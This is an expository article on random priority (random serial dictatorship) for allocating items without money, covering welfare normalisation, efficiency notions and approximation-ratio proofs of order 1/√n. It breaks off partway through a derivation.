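# Random priority and the welfare lost when items are allocated without money

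## The allocation problem and how its welfare is measured

One-sided matching is the problem of giving each member of a group exactly one item from a fixed set, when the members want different things and nobody pays. Economists also call it the house allocation problem. Universities face it when they assign rooms to an equal number of new students, and faculties face it when they assign course places. *Designing Random Allocation Mechanisms* (Budish, Che and colleagues, 2013) gives offices, parking spaces, work tasks, and jury and military duty as further examples.

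Money would make the problem easier, since a student's bid for the corner room would show how much they value it. But *Social Welfare in One-sided Matching Markets without Money* (Bhalgat, Chakrabarty and Khanna, 2011) notes that using money can be illegal or inconvenient. Budish and colleagues mention moral objections to pricing things like human organs, and the tendency of prices to favour the wealthiest people over the most deserving.

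Organisers commonly use a lottery, and the standard one is *random priority*, also called random serial dictatorship. It puts the agents in a random order, with every order equally likely, and each agent in turn takes its favourite among the items that remain. The procedure is simple, and nobody gains by taking anything but their favourite when their turn comes. But it ignores how strongly agents prefer one item to another. A student with a mild preference for the best room may take it before another student who would be miserable anywhere else. How much value an allocation rule can lose in this way depends on how value is defined, and much of the difficulty lies in defining it.

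### Agents, items and lotteries

There are n agents and n items. A *matching* gives each agent exactly one item. Each agent has a *valuation*, a list of numbers v(i, j) giving the worth of item j to agent i, and only the agent knows its own list. The numbers are von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, so they determine the agent's choices between lotteries as well as its ranking of the items. The agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected value. Suppose one agent values three items at 1, 0.9 and 0, and another values them at 1, 0.1 and 0. Both rank the items identically, but the first agent would rather have the second item for certain than toss a coin between the first and third items, while the second agent would rather toss the coin.

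*Social welfare* is the sum of the agents' values for the items they receive, or the expected sum when the allocation is random. Allocations are nearly always random because a fixed matching treats agents with identical preferences differently.

An agent cares only about its own chances, so for most purposes a table of probabilities is enough to describe a random allocation. The entry p(i, j) is the chance that agent i receives item j. Each row adds up to 1 because each agent gets one item, and each column adds up to 1 because each item goes to one agent.

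| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Agent B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Agent C | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

To produce all nine chances in the table, the organiser needs a single lottery over whole matchings, because drawing an item for each agent separately could give item 1 to both A and B. By the Birkhoff-von Neumann theorem, such a lottery exists for every table of chances whose rows and columns each add up to 1.

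The proof also shows how to split the table into weighted matchings. The rows of any k agents contain a total probability of k, and no column can hold more than 1 of it, so these agents have positive entries for at least k different items. By Hall's marriage theorem, a standard result on pairing, some matching therefore uses only positive entries of the table. The procedure gives this matching a weight equal to its smallest entry, subtracts that weight from each of its entries, and repeats with the remainder. The remainder's rows and columns still have equal sums, so the same argument applies. Each round turns at least one more entry into zero, so the process must end.

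In the table above, the smallest entry of the matching that gives item 2 to A, item 1 to B and item 3 to C is 1/6. Subtracting 1/6 from each of its entries leaves 1/2 in all three entries of the matching that gives item 1 to A, item 2 to B and item 3 to C. Subtracting 1/2 from each of those leaves a single matching, which gives item 3 to A, item 1 to B and item 2 to C, with weight 1/3. A lottery with chances 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3 over these three matchings reproduces the table. Designers can therefore choose the table first and find a lottery that produces it afterward.

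### Rules and reports

An allocation rule, or mechanism, turns the agents' reports into a matching or a lottery over matchings. An *ordinal rule*, such as random priority, uses only each agent's ranking of the items. A *cardinal rule* may also use their numerical valuations. Most rules in actual use are ordinal. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez explain in *Ordinal Efficiency and Dominated Sets of Assignments* that it is unrealistic to expect people to state their preferences over lotteries, and they consider this a major reason for the popularity of random priority.

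A rule is *truthful* if no agent can raise its expected value by misreporting, whatever the others report. This expected value is calculated over the rule's lottery, using the agent's true valuation. Researchers often call this property "truthful in expectation" when the rule is random.

A rule is *anonymous* if it ignores the agents' names, so that agents with identical reports receive identical lotteries. Requiring anonymity does not reduce the welfare a rule can guarantee. Filos-Ratsikas, Frederiksen and Zhang (2014), in *Social welfare in one-sided matchings*, show this by taking any rule and shuffling the agents at random before applying it. The resulting rule is anonymous, and it remains truthful if the original was. Its worst case is no worse, because the original rule's guarantee holds however the agents are ordered. A proof that no rule can do better than some limit therefore needs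 to consider only anonymous rules.

### Three notions of efficiency

Economists usually judge an allocation by whether it wastes opportunities for mutual gain, and with lotteries that criterion splits into three.

A lottery is *ex-post efficient* if it never produces a matching in which some agents could swap items and all benefit. It is *ordinally efficient* if no other lottery gives every agent at least as high a chance of getting one of its top k items, for every k, and gives some agent a higher chance for some k. It is *ex-ante efficient* if no other lottery gives every agent at least as much expected value and gives some agent more.

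Ex-ante efficiency is the most demanding of these conditions and ex-post efficiency the least. Ex-ante efficiency implies ordinal efficiency because better chances of a top-k item at every k give an agent a higher expected value, whatever values it places on the items. The expected value equals the value of the agent's last choice plus, for each k below n, the chance of a top-k item multiplied by the drop in value from the k-th choice to the next.

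The gap between the ordinal and the ex-post conditions is harder to see, and an example from Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez brings it out. Agents W and X rank four items 1, 2, 3, 4, while Y and Z rank them 2, 1, 4, 3. Suppose that W and Z each have even chances of items 1 and 3, while X and Y each have even chances of items 2 and 4. A coin toss can produce this table in two ways:

- Heads gives items 1, 2, 4, 3 to W, X, Y, Z, and tails gives them items 3, 4, 2, 1. Neither matching leaves room for a swap.
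- Heads gives them items 1, 4, 2, 3, and tails gives them items 3, 2, 4, 1. In both matchings X and Z would gladly trade.

Both lotteries give the agents the same chances, so ex-post efficiency depends on which lottery the organiser uses to carry out the table as well as on the table itself. The table also leaves X and Z worse off than they need to be. If they exchanged rows, each would have even chances of getting its first or third choice instead of its second or fourth, and W's and Y's chances would not change. Yet the lottery in the first bullet point is ex-post efficient.

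### An example with three agents

Suppose agent A values three items at 1, 0.9 and 0, and agents B and C both value them at 1, 0.1 and 0. These valuations belong to a family that Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues use to find the worst outcome of random priority for three agents.

All three agents rank the items in the same order, so under random priority the first agent to choose takes item 1, the second takes item 2 and the last takes item 3. Each agent therefore has a one-in-three chance of each item. A expects (1 + 0.9 + 0)/3, or about 0.63. B and C each expect (1 + 0.1 + 0)/3, or about 0.37. The total is 4.1/3, about 1.37.

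Suppose A gets item 2, and B and C toss a coin for items 1 and 3. A's value is 0.9 for certain, and B and C each expect 0.5. The total is 1.9, the most any matching can yield, and all three agents do better in expectation than under random priority.

| | Random priority | Item 2 to A, toss for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Agent B | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Agent C | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Total | 1.37 | 1.90 |

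Any anonymous ordinal rule would produce the same uniform lottery as random priority here, because it receives three identical rankings, must give the three agents identical lotteries, and has only one unit of each item. The uniform lottery passes the ex-post and ordinal tests despite the welfare loss. With identical rankings, raising one agent's chance of a top-k item lowers another's, so every possible lottery passes both tests. The uniform lottery fails only the ex-ante test, which uses the values. If A had the same values as B and C, every matching would have a total value of 1.1, and the uniform lottery would pass that test too.

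A rule that asks the agents for their values and picks the matching with the highest total is not truthful. Suppose B's value for item 2 is 0.6 instead of 0.1. The rule still gives item 2 to A, and B still gets the coin toss, which is worth 0.5. But if B claims that item 2 is worth 0.95, the rule gives it to B, who gains from the lie because 0.6 is more than 0.5. Hylland and Zeckhauser's pseudo-market, which uses artificial money, can reach the better allocation in the original example, but it isn't truthful either.

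In the example random priority secures 1.37 out of a possible 1.9, or 72 per cent. The *approximation ratio* of a rule is the lowest such share over all possible valuations:

ratio = minimum, over all valuations, of (expected welfare under the rule) ÷ (welfare of the best matching).

Strictly speaking, the ratio is an infimum, since the worst case may be a limit that no single set of valuations attains. It lies between 0 and 1, and higher is better. If A's middle value rises towards 1 while those of B and C fall towards 0, the share falls from 72 per cent to two thirds. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues find that two thirds is the exact ratio of random priority for three agents whose values run from 0 to 1. Some authors prefer the inverse of the ratio, the *distortion*, which is at least 1. *Fair metric distortion for matching with preferences* (2025) reports that the best distortion of any random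 rule is of order √n, which random priority attains.

### Why the values need a common scale

Von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities have no natural unit. Multiplying all of A's values by a thousand, or adding seven to each, leaves A's choices between lotteries unchanged but greatly changes the sum of the agents' values. Multiplying them by a thousand also changes the best matching in the example, which then gives A item 1 instead of item 2.

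Random priority cannot guarantee a good share of the best total welfare when agents' values are not on a common scale. Bhalgat and colleagues observe that the best total may come almost entirely from one agent getting one item. Other agents may also rank that item first, and if all n agents do, random priority gives it to the agent who values it most with probability only 1/n.

Unless something limits agents' values, no truthful rule can guarantee more than 1/n of the maximum welfare, as Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues note. Suppose all n agents value item 1 at 1 and every other item at 0. Their chances of receiving item 1 add up to 1, so at least one agent has a chance of 1/n or less. If that agent's value for item 1 rises to H, its chance cannot go up, because otherwise it could have gained by reporting H when its true value was 1. The expected total is then at most H/n + 1, whereas the best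 matching yields H. The guaranteed share can therefore be at most 1/n + 1/H, which approaches 1/n as H grows. Assigning the items uniformly at random already guarantees 1/n, because each agent then gets each item with that probability.

Researchers use two such limits. Under *unit-range*, each agent's values run from 0 for its least preferred item to 1 for its favourite. Under *unit-sum*, each agent's values are non-negative and add up to 1. The three-agent example has unit-range values. Dividing A's values by 1.9 and those of B and C by 1.1 makes them unit-sum. Random priority then yields a total of exactly 1 and the best matching about 1.38, so random priority's share of the best total is again about 72 per cent.

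The scales give agents different weight. Under unit-range, an agent who likes ten items almost equally has a value of nearly 1 for each of them, about as much as an agent who cares about a single item has for that item. Under unit-sum, the agent with broad tastes has only about a tenth as much value for each. Unit-sum also fixes the unit of measurement but not the zero. Adding 1 to each of A's values and dividing by the new sum gives roughly 0.41, 0.39 and 0.20, which again add up to 1 and describe the same choices between lotteries. The unit-sum scale is therefore definite only once someone has decided what counts as an item of no value. Unit-range fixes both the unit and the zero, but it does so by treating every agent's worst item as worthless.

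Normalising has both principled and practical justifications. Christodoulou, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2015), in *Social Welfare in One-Sided Matching Mechanisms*, interpret unit-sum as equal influence, with the values as a kind of scrip money that each agent spends on items. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, by Aziz, adds that a common scale removes the arbitrary choice of units and stops an agent from overwhelming the others with huge reported numbers. Aziz also acknowledges that normalising is partly a technical convenience, since unbounded utilities leave little hope of a reasonable guarantee. According to *Fair Utilitarianism*, Kenneth Arrow in 1951 credited the 0-to-1 scale to the philosopher Abraham Kaplan.

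### Whether the sum means anything

Utilities on a common scale can be added, but the total may not measure anything people should care about. Bhalgat and colleagues object that a cardinal analysis judges a rule by numbers that are only assumed to exist. They prefer the ordinal welfare factor, which depends only on rankings. It is the share of agents who do at least as well as they would in an arbitrary benchmark matching.

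Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues concede that maximising a sum is arguably less natural for von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities than in settings with money, because one must normalise the utilities before adding them. They reply that a growing literature accepts and defends the objective, that economic theory assumes underlying cardinal preferences even where nobody reports them, and that measures based on rankings do not identify the outcome with the greatest total happiness. Christodoulou and colleagues also make this last argument.

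In the three-agent example, every matching gives one agent its first choice, one its second and one its third. Any measure that uses only rankings and treats agents alike must therefore score all six matchings equally. But total welfare is 1.9 in two of them and 1.1 in the other four. All three agents would prefer a coin toss between the two better matchings to a uniform lottery over all six, and a measure that misses this unanimous preference has a serious gap.

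The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark, whose criticism *Fair Utilitarianism* summarises, argued that a sum of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities need not be a sum of well-being. These utilities represent an agent's attitude to gambles, and a separate argument is needed to show that they also measure how well the agent's life goes. Most papers in the field add utilities, but that does not answer the criticism.

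Aziz offers a better argument, which avoids comparisons between people. Suppose that a rule secures a share α of the best normalised total. Then no other lottery can give every agent more than 1/α times the expected value they get from the rule. If one did, its normalised total would exceed 1/α times the rule's total, and so would exceed the best possible total, which is impossible. This bound uses only the ratio between each agent's own expected values, so it holds however anybody's values are rescaled. In the three-agent example α is 0.72, so no lottery can raise the expected values of all three agents by more than 39 per cent. The coin-toss allocation comes close to this limit, raising A's expected value by 42 per cent and those of B and C by 36 per cent.

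*Nash welfare*, the product or geometric mean of the agents' expected values, also avoids the problem of units. Multiplying one agent's values by a constant multiplies the Nash welfare of every allocation by the same factor, so comparisons between allocations do not change. In the example, the geometric mean is 0.44 under random priority and 0.61 under the coin-toss allocation.

Aziz's defence works better for guarantees than for impossibility results. A theorem that some rule always secures a given share of the best total implies something that even a sceptic about adding utilities can accept. A theorem that no rule can secure more than a given share has no such implication, because a low total need not mean that everyone could do better. If A, B and C receive items 1, 2 and 3 respectively, the total is 1.1, only 58 per cent of the best. But A has its favourite item and B has its favourite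 of the other two, so no other allocation helps anyone without hurting someone else.

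## Random priority and its guarantee

Random priority achieves at least about 0.6/√n of the best possible total welfare for every set of unit-range or unit-sum valuations. Two groups of researchers independently proved results of this order in 2014, and both proofs rely on a few simple properties of the rule.

### The rule and its properties

Economists call the rule in which agents pick in a fixed order a *serial dictatorship*. Random priority chooses one of the n! possible orders of the n agents with equal probability, then runs the serial dictatorship for that order. *Random Serial Dictatorship is √2-Envy-Free* (Connor, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2026) lists random priority and its variants among the most common ways to assign dormitory rooms, and mentions that it is routinely used to allocate tickets to oversubscribed shows and games.

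The organiser can draw each agent uniformly at random from those still waiting instead of fixing the order in advance, because both methods make every order equally likely. Adamczyk, Sankowski and Zhang (2014) base their analysis on this round-by-round view in *Efficiency of Truthful and Symmetric Mechanisms in One-sided Matching*, and the second proof below uses it too.

An agent's report affects neither its place in the order nor the choices of the agents ahead of it, so it cannot change which items remain when its turn comes. An honest report gets the agent the best of those items. Honesty is therefore optimal for every order. This property, *universal truthfulness*, is stronger than truthfulness in expectation, because an agent who knew the order beforehand would still have no reason to lie.

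Random priority also gives each agent an expected value of at least the average of its values for the items. An agent among the first l to choose can always get one of its l favourite items, since at most l − 1 items have been taken. Its chance of getting one of its l favourites is therefore at least l/n for every l, which is its chance under a uniform draw from all the items.

When preferences are strict, random priority is ex-post efficient, meaning that every matching it produces is efficient. Suppose another matching made somebody better off and nobody worse off, and consider the first agent in the order whose item differs between the two. This agent must prefer its new item. But everyone ahead of it has the same item in both matchings, so the new item was still available when the agent chose, and the agent would have taken it. The lottery as a whole can still be ordinally inefficient,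 unlike the one produced by the probabilistic serial rule.

Equal treatment does not prevent envy. Connor and colleagues use an example of the following kind, adapted from earlier work:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Agent B | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent C | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |

Over the six possible orders, A gets item 1 three times, item 2 once and item 3 twice, which is worth 3.9/6 = 0.65 to it. B gets item 2 five times and item 3 once. A values B's chances at 4.5/6 = 0.75, so it prefers them to its own. A can't get them by copying B's ranking, because A and B would then compete for item 2. The mistaken belief that random priority is envy-free in expectation was common enough to appear in the Wikipedia article on the rule until recently.

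A's envy of B is limited, because A values B's lottery at no more than twice its own. The proof pairs each order with the one in which A and B trade places. When A is ahead, it likes its own item at least as much as B's. In the paired order, B chooses from the same items A had, so A values B's choice no more than the item A took when it was ahead. Adding the two cases gives the factor of 2. Connor and colleagues lower the factor to √2, about 1.41, and earlier examples come arbitrarily close to that number.

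### The best matching is always a possible outcome

Whatever the agents' values, some order produces the matching with the highest total. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues prove this with a cycle argument. In a matching with the highest total, at least one agent must hold its favourite item. If none did, each agent could point to the holder of its favourite. Following these pointers would eventually lead back to an agent already visited, and the agents on that cycle could exchange items so that each got its favourite. This would raise the total, which is impossible because it is already the highest.

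An agent who holds its favourite item can therefore go first in the order. Once that agent and its item are removed, the rest of the matching is a best matching for the remaining agents and items. By the same argument, one of those agents holds its favourite among the remaining items and can go second, and so on until the order is complete.

The argument requires only that no mutually beneficial exchange exists, so it works for any efficient matching. Caragiannis and Rathi (2022), in *Optimizing over Serial Dictatorships*, define the *price of serial dictatorship* as the worst-case ratio between the best possible total and the best total that any picking order can reach. They prove that this ratio equals 1 for matching, so some picking order always reaches the best possible total.

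In the three-agent example of the previous section, A values the items at 1, 0.9 and 0, and the other two agents value them at 1, 0.1 and 0. The two orders in which A picks second give the best total, 1.9, and the other four give 1.1, so the average is about 1.37. All of random priority's loss comes from drawing the order without regard to the agents' values. An organiser who chose the order after seeing reported values could avoid the loss if the reports were honest, but agents would then have a reason to misreport, as Caragiannis and Rathi acknowledge.

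### The theorem of 2014

The main theorem of Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues is that random priority has an approximation ratio of order 1/√n under both normalisations, meaning that the ratio lies between two constant multiples of 1/√n. The lower multiple is the guarantee. The upper one comes from particular bad instances, which also show that no other ordinal or truthful rule can have a ratio of a better order.

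The square root comes from combining two lower bounds on the total value that random priority achieves. The total is always at least 1, which is a decent share of the best total, v, when v is small. It is also at least of order v²/n, which is a decent share when v is large. The two bounds are about equal when v is near √n, where they guarantee a share of order 1/√n.

### Following the remaining welfare

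Adamczyk and colleagues assume only that all values lie between 0 and 1. Let v be the total value of one best matching, and call the item this matching gives an agent that agent's *target*. During a run of random priority, an agent and its target form an *intact pair* while the agent is still waiting and the target is still available. Let m be the number of agents still waiting and R the total value of the intact pairs. At the start m = n and R = v, and at the end m and R are both zero.

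Each of the m remaining agents is equally likely to choose next. If the agent's target is still available, it takes the target or something it likes at least as well, so it gains at least the value of its pair. If the target is gone, the agent may gain nothing. The expected gain in the round is therefore at least R/m.

Each pick can break two pairs. The agent who chooses leaves along with its own pair, which lowers R by R/m on average. It may also take another agent's target, and the value of that second pair is a collateral loss of at most 1. Over the whole run R falls from v to 0, so the R/m terms and the collateral losses together add up to v in expectation. Since the expected welfare is at least the sum of the R/m terms,

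expected welfare ≥ v − D,

where D is the expected total of the collateral losses.

Tracking the average R/m instead of R gives a bound on D. When an agent leaves with its own pair, R and m shrink in the same proportion in expectation, so the expected average does not change. Only collateral losses lower it, and a loss of L in a round with m agents waiting lowers the average by L/(m − 1). The average starts at v/n and cannot fall below zero, so the expected sum of these reductions is at most v/n.

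That sum acts as a budget for collateral losses, and early losses use up the least of it. A unit lost in the first round costs 1/(n − 1), a unit lost in the second costs 1/(n − 2), and so on. No round can lose more than one unit, so the cheapest way to lose D units is to lose one in each of the first D rounds. This costs

1/(n − 1) + 1/(n − 2) + … + 1/(n − D) ≥ ln(n/(n − D)).

The logarithm formula also covers values of D that are not whole numbers. The loss varies from run to run, but the logarithm is a convex function of D, so by Jensen's inequality the average cost is at least the cost of the average loss. Hence ln(n/(n − D)) ≤ v/n, which rearranges to D ≤ n(1 − e^(−v/n)). Substituting this gives

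expected welfare ≥ v − n + n·e^(−v/n) ≥ v²/(e·n).

With x = v/n, which lies between 0 and 1, the last step is to show that x − 1 + e^(−x) ≥ x²/e. The left side divided by x² decreases from 1/2 near x = 0 to 1/e at x = 1, so it is never less than 1/e.

In the three-agent example, the best matching gives item 2 to A, item 1 to B and item 3 to C, for a total value of v = 1.9. Whoever goes first takes item 1. If that is A or C, B loses item 1, a collateral loss of 1, so the expected loss in the first round is 2/3. If B or C goes first, item 2 is still available to A in the second round, but the other remaining agent has an even chance of choosing before A and taking it. This adds an expected loss of 2/3 × 1/2 × 0.9 = 0.3. The total expected loss D is therefore about 0.97, and the accounting guarantees a total value of about 1.9 − 0.97 = 0.93.

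The true figure is 1.37. The accounting leaves out the extra value agents get when they do better than their targets, and any value they still get after losing them. The formula v²/(e·n) is even cruder and gives only 0.44.

### Combining the two bounds

The bound v²/(e·n) is weak when v is small, so the guarantee also uses a lower bound of 1. Under unit-range, this holds because the first agent to choose gets an item worth 1. Under unit-sum, each agent gets at least the average of its values, 1/n, in expectation, so the n agents together get at least 1.

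Dividing both bounds by v shows that random priority secures at least 1/v of the best total, and at least v/(e·n) of it. The product of these two shares is 1/(e·n) whatever v may be, so the larger of them is at least

1/√(e·n) ≈ 0.61/√n.

For 100 agents, the guarantee depends on v as follows:

| Best total v | v²/(e·n) | Guaranteed welfare | Guaranteed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 | 1 | 20% |
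| 10 | 0.37 | 1 | 10% |
| 16.5 | 1.0 | 1 | 6.1% |
| 30 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 11% |
| 80 | 23.5 | 23.5 | 29% |

With 100 agents, the guarantee falls to its lowest level, about 6 per cent, when the best total is about 16.5. Since the organiser doesn't know v, the theorem guarantees only this 6 per cent.

The guarantee is pessimistic partly because of the last step of the proof. The constant 1/e is exact only when v = n, and the critical v is far smaller. Using v − n + n·e^(−v/n) directly raises the guarantee for 100 agents from 6.1 to 6.9 per cent, and for large n it gives about 1/√(2n). For small groups, 1/√(e·n) is far too low. With three agents it gives 35 per cent, while the exact ratio under unit-range is two thirds.

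Adamczyk and colleagues state the final result for unit-range. The floor for unit-sum comes from Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, who remark that Adamczyk and colleagues' bound, with some additional arguments, yields their own guarantees. The same reasoning covers agents whose favourite item is worth 1 but whose worst item is worth more than 0, since neither bound depends on the value of the worst item. If values are only required to lie between 0 and 1, the bound v²/(e·n) still holds but the floor does not. When v is 1, for instance, the guaranteed share is only 1/(e·n).

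### Counting good and bad agents

The proof by Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues first narrows down which valuations can be the worst case. For any ordinal rule that ignores the names of agents and items, suppose some agent has values well away from both 0 and 1. If all these middle values shift up or down by the same amount without changing the agent's ranking, every agent keeps the same lottery, because an ordinal rule uses only rankings.

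The rule's expected welfare and the value of the previously best matching are then both linear functions of the size of the slide. Their ratio has the form (ax + b)/(cx + d), which moves in only one direction as x changes, so the values can always be slid in a direction that does not raise the ratio. If another matching becomes best along the way, the rule's true share is even lower than this ratio. The slide continues until at least one middling value is close to 0 or 1. Repeating the step removes all the middling values without raising the share.

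Shifting values in this way lowers the share in the three-agent example from 72 per cent to its worst case of two thirds. Shifting A's middle value the other way, from 0.9 to 0.5, would raise the share to 82 per cent.

When every value is close to 0 or 1, the best total is close to a whole number k. In the best matching, k agents get an item worth nearly 1 to them, and the other n − k get items worth almost 0. Random priority's total is at least 1, so if k is below √n, it already achieves at least about 1/√n of the best total. The proof can therefore assume that k is at least √n.

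A waiting agent is *good* if its target is worth nearly 1 to it and is still available, and *bad* otherwise. At the start, k agents are good. A good agent who chooses gains nearly 1, while a bad one may gain nothing. Each round removes at most two good agents, the one who chooses and the one whose target that agent takes. After l rounds, at least k − 2l of the n − l waiting agents are good, so the next agent to choose is good with probability at least (k − 2l)/(n − l).

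Adding up these probabilities over the first k/2 rounds gives an expected welfare of order k²/n. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues divide this by the best total and round loosely to get a share of at least 1/(20√n) when n is 400 or more. For smaller n, expected welfare is still at least 1 and the best total is at most n, so the share is at least 1/n, which is more than 1/(20√n).

The proof needs an extra step for unit-sum valuations. If the best total is below 80√n, random priority gets at least 1/(80√n) of it, because its own total is at least 1. Otherwise, the proof converts the valuations into unit-range ones. It first lowers each agent's smallest value to 0. This reduces the best total by at most 1/n, because the best matching is the outcome of some picking order, and only the last agent in an order can end up with its least favourite item. The proof then adds an item that everyone values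 at 1 and an extra agent who values almost nothing else. These changes shift the totals by small constants, and half of the unit-range guarantee carries over.

### How the two proofs compare

Under unit-range, the explicit constants differ by a factor of about 12. For comparison, the last column shows the share that a uniformly random assignment achieves.

| Agents | Adamczyk and colleagues, 1/√(e·n) | Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 1/(20√n) | Uniform assignment, 1/n |
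|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12% | 1% | 4% |
| 100 | 6.1% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 400 | 3.0% | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| 10,000 | 0.61% | 0.05% | 0.01% |

With fewer than 400 agents, the bound 1/(20√n) is weaker than what a blind draw guarantees. The bound is enough for the theorem, which concerns only the order of magnitude, but it would be a badly misleading estimate for a hall of residence.

Most of the gap comes from rounding. Adding up the count of good agents exactly gives an expected welfare of at least k²/(4n), up to an error that vanishes as the values approach 0 and 1. Together with the lower bound of 1, this guarantees a share of 1/(2√n), or 5 per cent for 100 agents.

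The remaining difference arises because the count subtracts two good agents in every round, as though every agent who chose were good. When k is much smaller than n, most of the agents who choose are bad, and a bad agent can reduce the number of good agents by at most one. The first proof accounts for this because an agent's own departure reduces the remaining welfare by only R/m on average, so the remaining welfare falls by little more than 1 per round instead of 2. It therefore gives about v²/(2n) for small v, where the count gives k²/(4n).

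The first proof is also more general because it applies to any values between 0 and 1, so unit-sum needs no conversion. The second is more elementary, since after the sliding argument it only counts agents. Under unit-range, the sliding argument holds for every ordinal rule that treats all agents alike and all items alike. It narrows the search for such a rule's worst case to valuations in which each agent values every item near 0 or near 1.

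### Ties

Random priority needs a way to break ties only if agents can be indifferent between items. Connor and colleagues use a fixed tie-breaking rule, while Adamczyk and colleagues let an agent choose uniformly at random among its tied favourites.

The welfare guarantee holds under either way of breaking ties. The proof of the bound v²/(e·n) uses only the fact that an agent takes an item worth at least as much to it as its target, which is true however the agent breaks ties. For the other proof, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues add tiny amounts to the tied values so that the resulting strict ranking agrees with a tie-breaking rule fixed in advance. Random priority then produces the same lottery. The guarantee holds for the altered values, and because the added amounts can be arbitrarily small, it also holds for the original values.

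Efficiency is more fragile and can be lost when an agent likes two items equally. *Size versus truthfulness in the House Allocation problem* (Krysta, Manlove and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with two agents and two items. Agent A likes both items equally, and agent B wants only item 1. If A chooses first and takes item 1, B gets nothing it wants, although giving A item 2 would have satisfied both. When ties are broken at random, this happens one time in four, so if each wanted item is worth 1, the expected total is 1.75 out of a possible 2. If ties are always broken in favour of item 1, it happens half the time and the expected total falls to 1.5.

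Krysta and colleagues propose an extension that handles ties by postponing the choice between equally good items. An agent holds one of these items provisionally, and the rule moves the agent to another if that frees an item for an agent later in the order. They prove that this version is truthful and always produces an efficient matching.

*Efficiency in Random Resource Allocation and Social Choice* (2022) reaches the same result more abstractly, by having agents choose among whole matchings instead of items. The first agent keeps all the matchings it likes best, the second keeps its favourites among those, and so on down the order. The paper proves that any matching left at the end is efficient, even when preferences include ties. If another matching made somebody better off and nobody worse off, the first agent in the order who was not indifferent between the two would strictly prefer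 the other matching, and so would already have eliminated the one that survived.

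## Two instances that limit ordinal rules and truthful rules

Random priority guarantees a share of order 1/√n of the best total welfare, and no ordinal rule or truthful rule can guarantee a share of a better order. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues prove this limit with two sets of valuations, or instances. One limits every ordinal rule, truthful or not, and the other limits every truthful rule, including rules that use the agents' reported values. In both, about √n items account for nearly all the available welfare, and the rule cannot direct those items to the agents who value them most.

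### Shuffling the names

No single instance is bad for every rule, because some rule always favours the right agents. A rule that lets agent 7 pick first does well whenever agent 7 has the most at stake. The shuffle from the first section solves this problem by making any rule anonymous, and it keeps a truthful rule truthful. Shuffling a serial dictatorship, for example, produces random priority.

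On a given instance, the shuffled rule's expected welfare is the average of the original rule's welfare over the n! copies of the instance that differ only in which agent has which valuation. The best total is the same in every copy. So if the shuffled rule achieves only 10 per cent of the best total on some instance, the original rule achieves at most 10 per cent on at least one copy. That copy may differ from rule to rule, but the limit holds for all rules.

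The shuffled rule is still ordinal if the original was, because shuffling uses no values. Both proofs below can therefore assume an anonymous rule. When m agents submit the same report to such a rule, each has at most a 1/m chance of receiving any particular item.

### An instance against every ordinal rule

Suppose 100 agents all rank 100 items in the same order, from item 1 to item 100. For i from 1 to 10, agent i values each of the first i items at almost 1 and the rest at almost 0. The other 90 agents value item 1 at 1 and everything else at almost 0. Tiny differences between the values keep each ranking strict.

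The best matching gives item i to agent i for each i up to 10, for a total of about 10. But an anonymous ordinal rule receives 100 identical rankings, so it must give every agent a 1/100 chance of every item. Agent i then expects about i/100, and the ten agents together expect (1 + 2 + … + 10)/100 = 0.55. The other 90 expect 0.01 each, or 0.9 in all, which brings the total to 1.45, or 14.5 per cent of the best. The argument does not assume that the rule is truthful.

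Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues separate the high values by steps of 1/n and the low ones by steps of 1/n². With 100 agents, these steps raise the lottery's total to about 1.9. Smaller steps can bring it arbitrarily close to 1.45.

With k flexible agents instead of ten, the best total is about k, and the uniform lottery yields

(1 + 2 + … + k)/n + (n − k)/n = 1 + k(k − 1)/(2n).

For 100 agents, the outcome depends on k as follows:

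| Flexible agents k | Uniform lottery | Best total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.10 | 5 | 22% |
| 10 | 1.45 | 10 | 14.5% |
| 14 | 1.91 | 14 | 13.6% |
| 20 | 2.90 | 20 | 14.5% |
| 50 | 13.25 | 50 | 26.5% |

The loss is not severe when there are few flexible agents, because the best total is small, or when there are many, because even a blind lottery often gives them something they like. The share is lowest when k is close to √(2n), where it is about 1.41/√n. The published limit, 20/√n, is much looser and is trivial for fewer than 400 agents, because it exceeds 1.

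No other instance with identical rankings and unit-range values is worse. By the sliding argument of the previous section, it is enough to check valuations in which every value is near 0 or near 1. Suppose k agents, ordered by the ranking of their items, get an item worth nearly 1 to them in the best matching. The l-th of these agents gets item l or a later one, so it values at least the first l items near 1. Together, the k agents therefore have at least 1 + 2 + … + k high values. Each of the other n − k agents has at least one, and the uniform lottery yields 1/n of the total. The instance above has exactly this minimum number of high values. For three agents, k = 2 gives 2/3 of the best matching's welfare, which is the exact ratio of random priority.

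### Closing the gap for random priority

The limit of 1.41/√n is about 2.3 times random priority's guarantee of 1/√(e·n), or 0.61/√n. Under unit-range, a small change to the proof by Adamczyk and colleagues removes almost all of this gap. The guarantee uses the larger of two lower bounds on expected welfare, 1 and v − n + n·e^(−v/n), where v is the highest possible total welfare.

The two bounds barely overlap, so one can nearly add them. The second bound credits the first round with a gain of only v/n, the average value of an agent's target. The first agent actually gains 1. Correcting that one entry gives

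expected welfare ≥ 1 − v/n + (v − n + n·e^(−v/n)).

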